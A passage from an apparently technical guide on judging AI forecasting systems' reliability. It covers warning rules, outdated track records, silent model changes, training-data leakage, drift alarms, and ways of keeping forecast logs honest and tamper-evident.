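| Rule | Domains with a warning | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
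| Chance of weakness above 0.2 | Health, space, new domain | 2.67 |
| Observed excess error above 0.02 | Health, space | 2.92 |
| Fewer than 30 resolved questions | Space, new domain | 3.77 |
| Always warn | All six | 4.72 |
| Never warn | None | 5.12 |

The first rule is bound to do best in this comparison because these costs use the system's own probabilities. The comparison still shows that the 30-question rule misses domains like health, with a moderate record and poor results. The number 30 also has no special meaning for excess error. Salem and colleagues used it as a minimum group size because smaller groups could not meet their limit on wrong answers even with a perfect score.

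A fair test needs later outcomes and a measure that does not depend on the system's estimates. One such measure is the average Brier score of a hypothetical user who follows the reference when there is a warning and the forecast otherwise. Suppose excess error averages +0.025 on 200 warned questions and −0.005 on the other 800. Always following the forecast gives an average excess error of +0.001, and heeding the warnings lowers it to −0.004.

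Two rules can differ on this measure only on questions where one triggers a warning and the other does not. If there are 100 such questions out of 1,000, the average excess error on those 100 has a standard error of 0.02, so the test will rarely show which rule is better. When it doesn't, the developer should prefer the simpler rule, which is easier to explain and harder to manipulate.

Other measures test the whole ranking instead of one threshold. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes a curve that shows how the average error changes as a system withholds the forecasts it expects to be worst. Evaluators usually compare this curve with the one produced by a perfect ranking, which orders forecasts by their actual error. No system can achieve that ranking for yes-or-no events, because nobody can know in advance which 70% forecasts will fail. A ranking by number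 of resolved questions would be a fairer comparison.

### What makes a record out of date

A track record describes one version of the system on questions from one period. A new language model can change both the system's average performance and how its performance varies across domains. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.1 on geopolitics, though on only 34 questions. Across all the questions both models answered, Li and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 was worse by 0.009, a statistically significant difference.

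The model can also change without the developer's knowledge. Most developers rent a model from a provider and request it by a name that may later refer to a different version. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 rented model services every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. The developer should request a dated version where the provider offers one, and store the version's name with every forecast.

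New search tools can affect a forecaster's performance as much as a new model can. In the TimeSeek tests, GPT-5.2 did about as well as the market on politics questions without web search, but far worse than the market with it.

A track record can become less predictive even if the system stays the same. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested how well old results predict a fixed model's later performance in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. On a coding benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest available result was 12 months old rather than one month old. Using only the most recent month gave 45% less error than averaging the whole history.

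A developer should not copy that rule for forecasts, because a month may bring only a few outcomes in a domain. Gradual discounting suits forecasts better. The study also did not test forecasting, and performance did not always change in the same direction. GPT-5.6 models did better on recent news questions than on old ones, but worse on recent scientific citations. In forecasting, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that fixed models became gradually less accurate from May to August 2025.

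Finally, the mix of questions can change. Murphy later ran the same system on 23,150 resolved ForecastBench entries and found that the market questions in the original test had been unusually easy. The gap was 6.5 points on the paper's index, which corresponds to a rise in Brier score from 0.026 on the original test to about 0.05 on the wider set, with no change in the system.

Excess error is less sensitive to difficulty, but its overall average still depends on the mix of domains. Suppose it is −0.02 in one domain and +0.03 in another. If the second domain grows from 10% to 50% of questions, the average rises from −0.015 to +0.005 even though the system's performance in each domain hasn't changed. The developer can separate changes in the mix from changes in performance by recalculating the new average with the old domain shares.

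### Carrying a record over to a new version

Replacing the model makes the old reliability estimate more uncertain. Running the new version on old questions can reduce that uncertainty. The outcomes and the reference are the same for both versions, so the difference in their Brier scores equals the difference in their excess errors.

In the six-domain example, the old version's estimate for economics was 0.000, based on 300 questions. Suppose model changes typically shift a domain's score by 0.02, and the new version scores 0.010 better on the old questions. If the two versions' forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the standard error of that improvement is at most 0.1/√300 = 0.006.

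Leakage is the main problem, since the new model may have learned the outcomes in training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found average Brier scores of 0.11 on questions from before models' training cutoffs and 0.24 on later ones, while human scores hardly differed. The second row below allows for a leakage error of 0.02. The calculation treats the errors as independent.

| Evidence about the new version | Estimate | Standard deviation | Chance above 0.02 |
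|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.19 |
| Old questions, possible leakage | −0.005 | 0.018 | 0.08 |
| Old questions, no leakage | −0.009 | 0.012 | 0.01 |

A cleaner method is to run both versions on the same new questions for a month or two before the switch. Neither version can have been trained on the outcomes, and the paired comparison takes far fewer questions than building a new track record. The developer has to do this before the provider retires the old model.

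### Noticing a sudden decline

Detecting a decline from outcomes is slow. Suppose excess error in one domain jumps by 0.05 and has the usual standard deviation of 0.2. The developer needs about 125 outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the jump, which takes more than a year in a domain with ten outcomes a month. If the same fault affects every domain and 100 questions resolve each month, about five weeks of outcomes are enough. The developer should therefore monitor the pooled results as well as each domain.

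Both figures exclude the wait for questions to resolve. In the simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an alarm based on outcomes never went off when outcomes took months to years to arrive. Checks on the model's inputs gave occasional alerts that did not match the real changes. The model's own confidence is also a poor substitute for outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that estimates based on it typically overstate performance once the world has changed.

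More specific checks can catch technical faults within hours. The developer can send the model the same short prompts every day and look for changes in its answers. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. A jump in failed searches, or in the average gap between forecasts and market prices, can also be a sign of a fault. These signs are reasons to investigate, but they don't show that forecasts have become worse.

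Checking a forecaster's record more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer who runs an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points has about a 19% chance of at least one. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides intervals for the difference in two forecasters' performance that remain valid however often the developer checks and whenever they stop. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, so real declines take longer to confirm.

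Even an alarm with a mathematical guarantee can fail when its assumptions do not hold. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested an alarm designed to give false alarms in at most 5% of runs if the order of the data carries no information. It went off in at most one of 60 runs on artificial data of that kind, but in all 135 runs on unmodified real data streams.

The automatic response to the alarm also made some forecasts much worse. The streams were series such as electricity use, and the researchers do not claim they were free of changes, so the rate for a question-answering forecaster could be very different. But before using any alarm live, a developer should run it on quiet periods from the system's own history and count how often it goes off. When it goes off in live use, the safest immediate response is to widen the uncertainty in the reliability estimates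 while someone looks for the cause.

### When a warning stops the record from growing

A warning can persist because it discourages users from asking the questions whose outcomes would have removed it. In the six-domain example, the forecaster has an excess error of +0.08 on ten space questions. Suppose it is as good as its reference there, so its excess error on new questions averages zero. The estimated chance that it is weak then falls below the 20% warning threshold after about 85 more outcomes. That takes about two years at 40 outcomes a year, but more than eight if the warning causes users to ask three-quarters fewer questions. The users who keep asking may also ask different questions from those who stopped.

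As with abstention, the remedy is to forecast privately. Here, the forecaster answers a fixed number of questions in each domain every month, whatever users ask. Hospitals do something similar before they rely on a new AI tool. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes tests in the intended clinical setting that do not affect patient care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports one case in which radiologists could not see the AI's output, and researchers reviewed it afterwards. A forecaster's private questions should resemble those users asked before the warning appeared, or the record will grow without becoming more relevant.

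### Redrawn domains and missing forecasts

A developer can remove an unwanted warning by merging or splitting domains, without improving any forecasts. Suppose a domain has 60 questions with an excess error of +0.06, which gives a 77% chance of weakness under the earlier assumptions. Merging the domain with 300 questions at −0.01 lowers that chance to 3%. Splitting it into six domains of ten questions, all still at +0.06, lowers the chance to 37% in each. After the split, users would read that the system was untested, although the full record shows it was probably weak.

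A developer may have good reasons to redraw domains, for example when a new technology does not fit the old ones. It should publish the definitions with their dates, show results under both the old and new versions for a time, and judge the new domains on questions asked after the change.

Missing forecasts are harder to detect. If excess errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, deleting the worst 5% of forecasts lowers the mean by about 0.02, which is enough to make an average forecaster look skilled.

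Records can change after the fact, even in a widely used commercial database. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven downloads of analysts' share recommendations made between 2000 and 2007. From one download to the next, between 1.6% and 21.7% of matching entries differed. Some recommendations had changed, and some records or analysts' names had disappeared. The changes were not random, and they affected tests of whether analysts' stock-picking ability persists.

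Technical failures can distort a track record without any intent to mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 1,152 usable forecasts in the later half of Li and colleagues' questions, compared with 1,502 for most other models. In early tests by Murphy, Kimi K2.5 submitted an answer on 6.2% of market questions without the system's structured notes and 82.4% with them. Failed runs without notes were counted as forecasts of 0.5, so the notes seemed to improve forecasting, but they may mostly have prevented failed runs. Murphy left those results out of the comparison.

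The best protection is to log each forecast before its outcome is known, along with the model version, domain, reference forecast, reliability estimate and any warning. Logging the reference forecast prevents anyone from later switching to one that is easier to beat. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code that reveals nothing about the forecasts but would no longer match the log if anyone altered it. A hash cannot be used to detect forecasts that were never logged, so the system should log them automatically.

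Published question counts help readers notice when a score leaves questions out. For example, a developer might report that the system answered 84 of 120 questions in one domain, declined 30 and failed on six. Of those 120, 70 have resolved, 45 are open and five were too flawed to score. If the published score covers only 55 of the 70 resolved questions, readers can ask what happened to the other 15.
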